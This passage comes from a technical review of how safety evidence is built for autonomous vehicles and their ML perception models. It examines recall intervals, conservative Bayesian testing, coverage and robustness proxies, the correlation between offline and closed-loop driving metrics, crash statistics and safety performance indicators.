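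They then reduced the figure further with "trust discounting", which turns some belief into uncertainty when related evidence is imperfect. This evidence was the model's calibration, how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration was good, but the lower end of the interval still fell to 94%. Next they assumed different values for dataset coverage, the share of listed combinations of conditions that appear in the data. At 99% coverage the lower end was 91%, and at 90% it was 70%.

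The allowance for sample size is standard statistics and hard to dispute, but the other reductions are harder to justify. Poor calibration may cause misses, but the ten misses already lower the measured recall. The calibration discount has about the same effect as discarding half of the 480 pictures, and no measurement shows that recall in use is that uncertain. Herd and Burton acknowledge that more empirical work is needed to show how well such intervals capture the real statistical uncertainty. Their example therefore shows that the 98% figure is less certain than it looks, but it doesn't establish that the true figure is 94%.

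The counting formula can also understate uncertainty, because it treats each picture as a separate trial. If the 480 pictures were 30 frames each of 16 signs, and all the frames of a sign succeeded or failed together, the uncertainty would be about 0.11 instead of 0.004.

### Separate estimates for separate conditions

In CUBICS, Herd and colleagues express each of their separate guarantees for weather and light as an opinion. The detector in their example was YOLOv12-Large, which they trained on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 driving pictures with labels for weather and time of day. These are some of their results for people:

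| Conditions | People | Found | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures pooled | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The raw recall in fog is 0.23, and the two imaginary observations raise it to 0.25. The starting assumption matters more in fog than in clear weather. Changing a from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the fog estimate from 0.22 to 0.28 but leaves the clear-day estimate at 0.65.

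Herd and colleagues also combined the separate opinions into one, weighting each by how often its conditions occurred. For people, the average recall was still 0.653, but the uncertainty was about 21 times that of the pooled figure. The counting formula would give this much uncertainty for about 1,150 observations instead of 24,650. The 95% interval widened from about 0.6 percentage points either side of the estimate to about 2.8. For bicycles, cars and trucks, the uncertainty was 15 to 25 times that of the pooled figure.

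The narrow pooled interval would be correct for average recall if the 24,650 people were independent observations and the pictures were a random sample of real driving, so the widening does not prove it wrong. The wider interval allows for poorly covered conditions and for uncertainty about how often each condition occurs, but the study did not check whether it contains the true recall in use more reliably than the pooled one.

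The average stayed the same because the weights came from the same pictures as the recall figures. To estimate recall in use, developers need weights from the intended operation. If fog at dawn or dusk accounted for a tenth of a car's encounters with people, the average would fall to about 0.61.

Even a small share of wrong labels can hide a weakness in rare conditions. Suppose someone mislabels 1% of the people in clear daytime pictures as being in fog at dawn. That adds about 42 easy cases to the 22 real ones. By the counting formula, estimated recall in fog doubles to about 0.51, and the stated uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030.

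Finer categories would separate more of the hard cases, but they would also leave less data in each category. Ten features with three values each make 59,049 combinations, most of which would have no pictures. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that failures may cluster inside a category, for instance among people in dark clothing at night.

### What prior knowledge can add

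Developers usually know something about a car before they road-test it. For example, it may have a simple backup system that brings it to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with test results. It starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. In the Bayesian approach, 95% confidence means a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the limit, whereas in Kalra and Paddock's calculation it means that a car whose rate was exactly at the limit would have a 5% chance of passing.

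It is hard to justify a complete prior, and when a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior's shape. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement, such as 90% confidence that the car has met an engineering goal. From all the priors consistent with that statement, it uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the safety claim. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to driverless cars. For a test without failures, the result is:

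confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

- ε is the engineering goal for the failure rate.
- θ is the confidence, before the test, that the car has met this goal.
- p is the failure rate that the developer wants to rule out, which must be higher than ε.
- n is the number of miles without a failure.

Under the worst prior, a car that missed the goal has a failure rate only just over the limit, where a test is least likely to expose it.

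Zhao and colleagues took a goal of one hundredth of the human fatality rate and calculated how many miles without a death would show that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. It takes 69 million miles with 90% prior confidence that the car meets the goal and 476 million with 10%, compared with 275 million without a prior. For the sign detector's limit, with a goal one hundredth as high, the same formula gives about 3,800 encounters with 90% prior confidence and 26,000 with 10%, compared with 15,000 without a prior.

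The first case requires fewer miles almost entirely because of the prior, since the 69 million miles only raise confidence from 90% to 95%. A developer who began at 95% would need no miles. The argument depends on whether the developer can defend the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later turned out to have no safety faults. That seems feasible for a simple emergency stop but much harder for a new neural network.

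A single death can reverse the advantage. To support a limit of about four deaths per billion miles after one death, the conservative method requires 3.9 billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence that the car met the goal. A standard Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand requires about 1.2 billion. The death is strong evidence against the car having met the goal, because a car that had met it would very rarely kill anyone.

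A calculation that is conservative about one quantity can be optimistic about another. Zhao and colleagues show, for example, that the prior that gives the lowest confidence that the failure rate is below a limit can understate the expected failure rate.

### Gaps in the records

The method also depends on what the records contain. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to overrule a car's driving software. In their illustrative log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor twice intervenes needlessly and twice fails to intervene when it should. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor couldn't tell how many were dangerous. They find that even seemingly cautious ways of handling such data can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

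Some errors are also hard to identify afterwards. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, braking may still have been unnecessary. Checking this requires reconstructing what would have happened otherwise, usually in a simulation, and the answer then depends on the simulation. Successive decisions on one journey are also related, so Salako and Muhammad treat their independence as an approximation at best.

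### New places and new versions

Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in city A, which is enough for the claim there. The company now wants to make the same claim for city B. Zhao and colleagues calculate the further miles from the company's confidence that the car is at least as safe in B as in A:

| Confidence that B is no worse | Further miles without a death in B |
|---|---|
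| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

With a doubt of only 1%, the company needs 19 million miles in B. With a doubt of 20%, it needs more miles in B than it needed in A, even though it also has the record from A. This is because the company had 90% prior confidence that A met the engineering goal, but for B it has only the weaker belief that B is no worse than A. If it could justify the same 90% for B directly, it could start again and would need only 69 million miles.

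A longer record of safe miles in A reduces the miles needed in B only up to a point. After a very large number of safe miles in A, the miles needed in B start to rise, because the worst-case calculation gives more weight to the possibility that A is exceptionally safe and B is not.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a milder change, from winter to summer in one city. They assume 80% prior confidence in the goal for each season and 90% confidence that summer is no worse. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter driving scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios, adding the 1,000 winter ones raises confidence in the claim from 84% to 90%, and further winter evidence adds little.

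The 90% is based on a fall in the share of difficult scenarios, from 14% in winter to 9% in summer, but no rule is given for deriving it from that fall. The comparison also depends on which scenarios count as difficult. Summer may have less rain but more cyclists, and coping well with wet roads does not necessarily show that a car can cope with cyclists.

Software updates raise the same problem. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), testing supports a reliability claim only for the version of the software that developers tested. Zhao and colleagues apply their two-city formula to the old and new versions, which requires the company to have a justified level of confidence that the new version is no worse. A higher average score is weak support for this, as versions A and B of the pedestrian detector showed.

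A component such as the sign detector is easier to retest than a whole car. The team can run 15,000 recorded approaches through each new version without driving them again, because the detector's output does not change what the camera recorded. But once the team has used failures on these recordings to guide retraining, it needs new recordings for the test.

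## Whether model scores predict unsafe behaviour

A large test can measure a model's score precisely, but the score supports a safety argument only if models with better scores cause less harm. Researchers have checked this indirectly by comparing scores with the faults that tests expose, with accuracy on new photographs, and with driving in a simulator. None of these studies counted injuries, and crash data from real roads are separate evidence.

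### Neuron coverage and faults

Testers of ordinary software often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests run. This is of little use for a neural network, because almost any picture runs the same lines. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage instead, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. On three networks that read handwritten digits, a standard set of 10,000 test images covered 58%, 76% and 84% of the neurons. If the uncovered neurons contribute to behaviour that the tests missed, tests that activate them should expose more faults.

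Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a test suite activates, predicts how many errors the suite finds. They used eight networks, two of which predict steering angles from a car's front camera. They built 2,095 test suites of 100 images each using adversarial attacks, which look for small changes to an image that make a network answer wrongly. An extra term in the attack rewarded changes that activated more neurons. For each of 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold, they correlated the suites' coverage with the share of images the network got wrong. Only two of the 64 correlations were strong and positive, and 33 were negative.

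The experiment's design explains part of this result, because an attack that must also activate neurons has less freedom to fool the network. The average success rate fell from 65% to 35% as the weight on coverage rose. But Harel-Canada and colleagues also examined test suites made by two earlier tools, including DeepXplore, and found no strong positive correlation between coverage and faults there either. They also raised the coverage of a balanced set of digits by about 40%, after which the network classified 45% of the images as an 8. Eights tend to activate many neurons, so turning other digits into eights is an easy way to increase coverage.

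Coverage describes a set of tests run on a model, so even a strong correlation between coverage and faults found would help testers choose tests without showing that a model with high coverage is safer. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) came closer to testing whether such models are safer in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They compared 100 networks, 75 of which they had retrained on adversarial images. They found limited correlation between eight coverage measures and two robustness measures, and concluded that improving coverage does not help improve robustness. The robustness measures are also proxies for safety, since they estimate how sensitive a network is to small changes in its input.

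Later, more elaborate coverage measures have created new problems. Neural Coverage, from 2023, drops the threshold and measures how widely neurons' outputs vary. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that adding tests can then lower coverage. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. The measure's inventors avoid this by updating the value only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In this example, it is 62.5 if the smaller outputs come first and 100 if they come last.

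Kim and colleagues shuffled two standard image test sets 20 times each and found that changing the order alone could lower the measure's value by up to 10.4%. The measure also has no upper limit, so nobody can say what value would be enough. Both flaws make it unsuitable as a measurement target, regardless of what it correlates with. Kim and colleagues also argue that coverage and fault finding are different aims, since a test suite of only rare cases can expose many faults while covering little. Most earlier studies counted only adversarial images as faults, and there is still no comprehensive benchmark of the mistakes developers actually make.

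### Robustness to artificial and natural changes

Adding noise, blur or artificial fog to test pictures is much easier than waiting for bad weather. In 2019, Burton and colleagues called the link between one kind of robustness analysis and contract performance "unclear". *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) measured a closely related link on 204 image classifiers.

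They first had to separate robustness from general quality. Suppose model A gets 80% of standard test pictures right and 75% of a new set, while model B gets 90% and 76%. B does better on the new pictures, but it also loses far more accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness as:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new pictures − accuracy expected from the standard test

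The expected accuracy comes from a line fitted to 78 ordinary models. If that line predicted 70% for A and 81% for B, A's effective robustness would be +5 points and B's would be −5.

The main comparison used new photographs from ImageNetV2, which was collected to reproduce the test set of ImageNet, a widely used image collection. Across the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on these photographs had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to artificial corruptions such as noise and blur, and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. Accuracy on the standard test was a much better predictor. Among the ordinary models, it explained nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 95% of the variation on another set that showed objects in unusual scenes.

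An average over many image corruptions might hide a few that are useful predictors. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to brightness changes or blur was more closely related to robustness on new datasets, but training models on brightened or blurred pictures did not make them substantially more robust on those datasets. A developer who trained for such a test could therefore raise the score and gain little on real photographs. This is the risk when a proxy and a goal share a cause.

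The study covers a limited range of conditions. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs, so the result does not rule out artificial fog as a guide to real fog. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested that kind of match on models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, person, car and so on. All the models had learned from the same set of street pictures. The researchers compared scores on artificially altered versions of such pictures with scores on photographs taken in real bad weather and at night:

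| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 changes | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that artificial changes are a reliable proxy overall, though not for every condition. The overall claim is too strong for a safety argument. They correlated raw scores, so a model that is better at everything ranks high under both artificial and real changes. Effective robustness removes this effect. Artificial frost also predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, which would be odd if the correlations arose because artificial weather resembles real weather. A carmaker who needs evidence about fog would learn little from the average of 0.76 and would still need pictures of real fog.

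### Prediction error and driving

Developers can test a detector offline on recorded data, but recordings are a poorer test of a system that steers. If the system drifts towards the kerb, the kerb appears closer in its next image, and a recording of a good driver doesn't include that image. In closed-loop testing, usually in a simulator, the system's actions determine what it encounters next.

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) compared offline and closed-loop tests of 45 neural networks that steered a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. An automated expert controlled the throttle and brake. The offline score was the difference between the network's steering angle and the expert's on recorded images. The closed-loop score was the share of 25 trips that the network completed in a town and weather it had not trained on.

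Mean squared error, the usual offline score, had a correlation of only 0.39 with success, so it explained about 15% of the variation. Two of the networks had the same squared error in the new town, 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%. Codevilla and colleagues examined another pair with similar errors and found that one network crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, a mistake too brief to change the average error much.

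Changing the formula raised the correlation somewhat. Mean absolute error, which gives less weight to large mistakes, had a correlation of 0.61. The best formula, based only on whether the network steered left, right or straight on, reached 0.65. Weighting errors by speed did not help, although a mistake at high speed seems more dangerous.

Changing the test data helped more. The correlation for squared error rose from 0.39 to 0.77 when the recordings included pictures from two side cameras, each turned 30 degrees away from the road ahead. The side views resemble what a car would see after going off course, so they test whether the network would steer back. Developers may therefore gain more from recording the situations that follow a mistake than from searching for a better formula.

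Codevilla and colleagues calculated all these correlations after discarding the worse half of the models by offline score. This narrows the range of scores and probably lowers the correlations, but it suits a developer choosing between reasonably good models. They also used offline scores to choose models in 12 comparisons, each between versions that differed in one respect, such as network depth. Choosing by squared error found the best driver six times. Choosing by an error count that tolerates larger deviations in sharp turns found it ten times, though that count's correlation with success was only 0.64.

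Even among the closed-loop measures, the average share of the route completed had a correlation of only 0.44 with the distance driven between infractions, such as collisions or driving on the pavement. A score could therefore predict one kind of good driving but not the other.

### Errors that change the planned path

*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion et al., 2020) proposes planning KL-divergence, a metric that weights a detector's errors by how much they change where the car would go.

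The method needs a planner, a neural network trained on recorded drives to predict a car's future positions from the objects around it. The planner runs once with the true objects and once with the detector's. The score adds up the differences between the two predictions:

PKL = Σ D(p(x | true objects) ‖ p(x | detected objects)), summed over future moments

- x is the car's position at a given moment, up to about four seconds ahead.
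- p is the probability that the planner gives to each position.
- D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For sets P and Q, it is Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) ÷ Q(x)).

*Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) explains that a perfect detector scores 0 because the planner makes the same prediction from the detected objects as from the true ones. Suppose that, with the true objects, the planner gives a 90% chance that the car will stop before a crossing and a 10% chance that it will continue. If the detector misses the pedestrian and the figures become 10% and 90%, the divergence at that moment is about 1.76. If the missed person is on a distant pavement and the figures only change to 89% and 11%, the divergence is about 0.0005, although both misses lower recall by the same amount.

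This brings the score closer to what the car does, but a large change of plan is not always dangerous. If the detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there and the chance of stopping rises from 10% to 90%, the divergence is again 1.76. A needless stop therefore counts as much as a failure to stop, though it is usually less likely to kill someone. The score also depends on a planner that may react differently from the one in the car.

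Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, calculated planning KL-divergence for every entry in a public contest for object detectors. This metric was only somewhat correlated with mean average precision, the usual detection score, and it responded differently to dense traffic, speed, bends and junctions. It therefore measures something average precision misses. But both are offline scores, so a disagreement between them cannot show which better predicts how a car drives.

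The closed-loop evidence on detection scores concerns a different measure, the nuScenes Detection Score. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) reports that a 2023 study by Schreier and colleagues found an improved correlation between this score and driving scores in CARLA. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) also weights errors by their effect on control, but for a different task, predicting how other road users will move, and it tests the effect on driving in a simulator. It avoids KL-divergence because that measure assumes a degree of randomness that some controllers lack. A fair test of planning KL-divergence would compare how well it and average precision predict collisions, using the same detectors in the same cars.

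### Errors where the model is unsure

Aich and colleagues repeated the comparison of offline and closed-loop tests under harder conditions. Their systems controlled speed as well as steering, on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km. The main outcome was the driving score, which is the share of the route completed multiplied by penalties for infractions. They made 82 variants of one driving model by changing the image-processing network, the sensors and the length of training. They also switched off a random 10% to 30% of some variants' neurons during the test.

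The two formulas that did best in 2018 now did worse. The one that checks only left, right or straight on fell from 0.65 to 0.22, and the one that tolerates deviations in sharp turns fell from 0.64 to 0.56. The earlier figures were for completed trips, a different outcome from the later ones. Still, a proxy validated on simple roads was clearly much less useful on harder ones.

Aich and colleagues suspected that failures occur mainly in situations where the model is unsure. To estimate how unsure it is about a picture, they ran the model several times with different neurons switched off and measured how much its answers varied. They then gave errors on those pictures more weight:

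UWE = Σ βₜ × average of (uᵞ × Lₜ)

- Lₜ is an ordinary error measure, such as absolute or squared error.
- u is the variance of the model's answers for a picture.
- γ sets how strongly uncertainty counts.
- βₜ is the weight of each error measure in the total.

An invented example shows the effect of the weighting. Model A has an error of 1 on each of 100 pictures. Model B has an error of 0.5 on 95 easy pictures and 10.5 on five hard ones, so its average error is also 1. If u is 0.1 for easy pictures and 1 for hard ones, and γ is 1, the weighted average is about 0.15 for A and 0.57 for B. B is therefore worse on the weighted score, which is probably the right ranking if cars crash in the hard situations.

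The weighted error had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, so it explains just under half of the variation in that score. The correlation was 0.08, or about 13%, higher than that of the best earlier measure. Aich and colleagues optimised the weights βₜ, and if they did so on the same 82 variants, part of the gain may come from fitting the weights to those variants. The variants also have much in common, so they provide less evidence than 82 separately designed systems would.

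Estimating uncertainty from several separately trained models raised the correlation to 0.80. Using one fixed model's uncertainty to weight every model's errors gave 0.67 or 0.73, depending on how long that fixed model had trained. The method therefore does not seem to require each model's uncertainty to reflect its own weaknesses. It may work mainly by picking out hard pictures, which developers could also do by labelling them.

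The researchers also tried the measure on small real vehicles. In an indoor setting with traffic lights and with toy robots and dinosaurs crossing the path, it had the strongest correlation with all five driving measures. On longer outdoor routes, it predicted success best but ranked second to the unweighted error in predicting the driving score. These tests show that the idea is not limited to one simulator, but driving a remote-controlled car on a pedestrian plaza is very different from driving a full-sized car in traffic.

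### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results from two widely used benchmarks for driving systems. NAVSIM, the offline benchmark, gives a system recorded sensor data, has it plan a path for the next four seconds, and checks that path against the recorded movements of other road users, which do not change in response. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test on 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, where other road users react to the system.

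NAVSIM combines five sub-scores into one composite:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) ÷ 12

- NC is for avoiding collisions that would be the system's fault.
- DAC is for staying on the drivable area.
- TTC is for keeping enough time to avoid a collision.
- C is for comfort.
- EP is for progress along the route.

Because NC and DAC multiply the rest, a serious collision in a scene reduces that scene's score to zero. Wang and colleagues found eight systems with complete results on both benchmarks:

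| System | Composite (NAVSIM) | Collision sub-score | Progress sub-score | Driving score (Bench2Drive) | Routes without infractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 | 16% |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 30% |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 | 31% |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 | 50% |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 | 50% |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 | 42% |
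| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 70% |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 | 60% |

The rank correlation (ρ) between the composite and the driving score is 0.90. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only eight systems, with a rough 95% interval of about 0.5 to 0.98. The composite probably ranks systems of this kind much better than chance, but the true correlation could be moderate.

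Wang and colleagues contrast this with displacement error, the distance between a system's planned path and the one a human driver took. They report a rank correlation of −0.36 with the driving score, too weak to distinguish from chance. The correlation should be negative, since less error should mean better driving. That comparison covers only seven systems, most of them different from the eight above, and uses a different scoring protocol. Recalculating the correlation from the seven published pairs gives about −0.14. With so few systems, either figure is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from strongly negative to moderately positive.

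Three systems appear in both comparisons, which allows a more direct check. Displacement error ranks UniAD first, Hydra-MDP second and Hydra-NeXt third. Driving scores rank them in the opposite order, as does the composite. Three systems are too few to prove much, but the result agrees with an earlier study, cited by Wang and colleagues, in which a simple network achieved leading displacement errors using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no data about the road.

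### The weak result for collisions

The collision sub-score's result is the most troubling for a safety argument. Its rank correlation with the driving score is 0.45, compared with 0.83 for progress. DAC × EP, which omits the collision sub-score, ranks the eight systems as well as the full composite does (ρ = 0.90 for both).

Wang and colleagues attribute the weak result to a ceiling effect. All eight collision sub-scores lie between 97.8 and 99.5, leaving little room for differences to show. A safety engineer, however, would compare how far each score falls short of 100. UniAD falls short by 2.2 points and SafeDrive by 0.5, more than a fourfold difference.

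SafeDrive has the best collision sub-score but only the fifth-best driving score, and excluding it raises the correlation for collisions from 0.45 to about 0.67. With eight systems, the 95% interval for 0.45 is roughly −0.4 to 0.9, so the data cannot establish that progress is the better predictor.

Wang and colleagues say that SafeDrive drives so cautiously that it incurs penalties for slowness in the closed-loop test. Their own figures fit this explanation poorly, because SafeDrive has the third-best progress sub-score, ahead of VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both beat it in that test. They also say that the protocol behind the eight driving scores counts slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. SafeDrive may have had another problem in closed-loop driving, perhaps in how it reacts to other traffic, but the published totals do not show what it was.

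The driving score is also a proxy. It comes from a simulator and rewards progress as well as safety. A system that completes a route but hits a pedestrian scores 50 out of 100, because hitting a pedestrian halves the score, while a system that stops safely after 40% of the route scores 40. The collision sub-score's weak correlation with the driving score therefore does not show that the sub-score fails to predict collisions. Testing that would require each system's collision rate in the closed-loop test. Similarly, the correlation of 0.90 could be high even if the composite mainly predicted how far a system gets.

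The share of routes completed without any infraction puts the eight systems in the same order as the driving score, so the result for this composite score does not depend on the exact size of the penalties. This is a possible defence of the driving score, but the share also rewards progress, because a route counts as a success only if the system finishes it.

### What a NAVSIM score could support

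The eight systems come from different teams and differ in their networks, sensors and training data, so the comparison suits a choice between suppliers better than the release of a new version. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo study that is more relevant to a release because it compared models from a single design family. As the models grew with more data and computing power, offline error and closed-loop failure rates followed a regular mathematical relationship, which did not hold between different designs. A developer could look for such a relationship among its own versions, but would have to check it again after a major redesign.

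The correlation is also high partly because the systems' driving scores range widely, from 46 to 89. Among the three systems with the highest composites, the order is much less clear. SafeDrive and SparseDriveV2 differ by only 0.4 points on NAVSIM but by 22 points in driving score, while repeated runs of one system vary by about 5 points. In Aich and colleagues' experiment, which compared variants of one design, the NAVSIM composite predicted driving less well than their uncertainty-weighted error did.

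Even if the composite ranks systems well, it may not predict a new system's driving score precisely enough to serve as a target. A straight line fitted to the eight pairs predicts a driving score of about 80 for a new system with a composite of 92, with a 95% prediction interval from about 60 to 100. A system that met a target of 92 could therefore have a driving score similar to Hydra-MDP's or higher than any of the eight.

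The comparison also includes no system near an acceptable level of risk. SparseDriveV2, which did best in the closed-loop test, failed to complete 66 of the 220 routes without an infraction. The routes are deliberately difficult, so this result does not predict performance in ordinary driving. But the tests came nowhere near measuring failure rates as low as one hazardous failure per million kilometres, and no NAVSIM score in the table could show that a system meets such a limit.

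## Whether early warning signs in use predict harm

Once a system is in use, its developers and regulators can count injuries directly, and can check whether milder events gave a reliable warning.

These events form a kind of ladder, with test scores at the bottom, then near misses, minor crashes, injuries and deaths. Each rung has fewer events than the one below because most sequences stop early. Usually someone brakes in time, and most collisions are too slow to hurt anyone. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, give figures for about 50 million miles that Waymo's taxis drove without a human driver:

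| Outcome, 2021–2024 | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported crash | 372 | Unknown |
| Serious enough to report to the police | 64 | 203 |
| Someone injured | 14 | 75 |
| Someone killed | 0 | 1.1 |

The human figures are scaled down from 222 billion miles of driving in the same areas and years. Another seven Waymo crashes may have involved injuries, none of them fatal. The absence of deaths is very weak evidence about Waymo's fatality rate, since human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of covering 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

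Less severe events supply data sooner, but they may not mean the same thing for a driverless car as for a human driver. Researchers often treat a crash as serious if a vehicle needed a tow. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined US crash reports from all operators of automated cars. In 791 crashes only the automated car needed a tow, and in 159 the other vehicle did. Jang attributes the difference to fleet operators towing any car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage. When every tow was counted, reversing crashes made up about ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. No serious reversing crashes remained when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

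### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator lets engineers keep checking a claim in the assurance argument. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) define it by a metric, a threshold, and an exposure, the amount of use over which the threshold applies. Under one of their indicators, an aircraft may run off the side of the runway at most once in a million taxi operations. Exceeding the threshold counts against the claim even if nobody was hurt.

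A single occurrence disproves a claim that an event never happens, but a claim about the event's rate is harder to refute. Suppose the threshold is one event in a million operations. A system whose true rate is exactly at the threshold still has a 26% chance of two or more events in a million operations, and a system with twice that rate has a 41% chance of one or none. Engineers can treat a breach of the threshold as a reason to investigate, but they need more data before they conclude that the rate is too high.

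### Revising the risk of an aircraft leaving the runway

Denney and Pai want indicators to reveal "practical drift", in which operators gradually relax safety measures to improve performance. Because no accident follows, the system seems as safe as before, although its safety margins have shrunk, much as they do when drivers routinely exceed the speed limit.

Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to estimate its distance from the runway's centre line. They draw the risk as a bow tie diagram, with causes on the left, the hazard in the middle and the harm on the right. The causes include a faulty controller and obscured runway markings. The hazard is straying too far from the centre line, and the harm is leaving the runway. Barriers lie along the paths from cause to hazard to harm. One disengages the network when its estimates can't be trusted, and another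 applies the emergency brakes.

Each cause has a probability, and each barrier has an "integrity", the probability that it works when needed. The risk model combines these into a probability of leaving the runway, so a change in any indicator can be converted into a change in risk. Denney and Pai illustrate this with invented figures:

1. Before deployment, the barrier that disengages the network works in 24 of 32 tests, so its estimated integrity is 0.75. The indicator allows two failures in ten taxi operations.
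2. To clear the runway faster, operators let the network stay in control for longer. The barrier then fails, by its original definition, in four of the next ten operations.
3. Bayesian updating adds these results to the earlier tests, which gives an integrity of (24 + 6) ÷ (32 + 10), or about 0.71. The estimated chance of obscured markings also rises, from 5% to 6.7%.
4. The risk model now puts the probability of leaving the runway at 2.4 in 100,000, up from 1.6. The ratio of the two, about 1.49, is called the risk ratio.

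The level is still "low" on aviation's coarse risk scale, so the change is visible in the risk ratio but not on the scale. If operators also delay the emergency brakes, the probability rises to about 24 in 100,000, or 15 times the original. That exceeds the acceptable level even if no aircraft has yet left the runway.

The method is sound in outline, but the example has weaknesses that a real application would have to fix. A barrier that worked exactly as well as it did in the tests would breach its indicator 47% of the time. The update also pools results from before and after the operators changed the barrier, so the old tests dilute the evidence that the barrier has become worse.

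The example is also inconsistent about how often the aircraft needed the barrier. The integrity calculation assumes that the barrier was needed in all ten operations and worked in six. The calculation for obscured markings assumes that they were obscured only four times, so the barrier was needed only then and failed every time. Changing either assumption to match the other raises the risk from obscured markings to about 1.8 or 2.2 times its original level, depending on which one is changed, instead of 1.5. Engineers therefore need to record how often a barrier was needed as well as how often it failed.

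### Consistency between indicators and the safety case

Denney and Pai also define what it means for a set of indicators to match an assurance argument. They use two operations. F takes an argument and extracts its indicators, while G takes a set of indicators and builds a bare argument around them. The two match if:

G(F(argument)) ≤ argument

F(G(indicators)) = indicators

The sign ≤ means that the argument on the right includes all the reasoning in the one on the left and may add more. In practice, every claim with a number in it needs an indicator, and every indicator must support a claim. If the argument assumes that markings are obscured in 5% of operations but nobody measures how often this happens, the indicators don't match the argument.

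This check tests whether the argument and the indicators match, so it would not detect a hazard missing from both. Denney and Pai only outline the formal theory, and they leave out cases where engineers replace a barrier.

### Human takeovers

A disengagement is a switch from automated to human driving, often because a safety driver takes over to prevent an accident. California's records once made disengagements per mile a popular measure of progress. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* reports that the lowest rate any manufacturer achieved in the state fell from 195 per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019.

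The fall is hard to interpret because the records don't show which types of road the cars used, some safety drivers intervene more readily than others, and some manufacturers leave out takeovers they consider unnecessary. A company could lower its takeover rate by moving to easier roads or by telling its drivers to wait longer before intervening, which would make testing more dangerous.

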